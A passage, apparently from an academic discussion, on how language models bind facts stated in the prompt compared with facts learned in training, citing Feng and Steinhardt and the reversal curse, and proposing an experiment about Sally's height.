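All the experiments on language models in this section put the facts to be bound in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt emphasise that this is different from recalling a fact learned in training. A model can't have stored in its weights that this particular Bob lives in Thailand, so the connection has to be in its activations. A fact from the training text has to come from the weights, and the model may not store it with the same kind of label. The two kinds of fact can behave very differently, since the reversal curse affects facts learned in training but not facts stated in the prompt.

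Binding in a prompt may still be the more direct test of the generality constraint, because the constraint requires a thinker only to understand a thought, not to believe it already. The model's ability to bind also carries over between prompts, because the weights that attach and match the labels stay the same.

The model may have no lasting representation of Sally. If it represents her only as the first person in the prompt, that label disappears when the conversation ends and may apply to someone else in the next one. By contrast, the model can use what it learned about Texas in training whenever a prompt mentions the state. To test whether a model can combine facts learned in training with facts in the prompt, a researcher could train it on the fact that Sally is short, state in the prompt that the stool is for the shortest girl in the class, and ask who should have it. If the model succeeds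 only when the prompt also gives Sally's height, it can connect Sally with shortness when the prompt states the connection, but not when it has to recall it from training.
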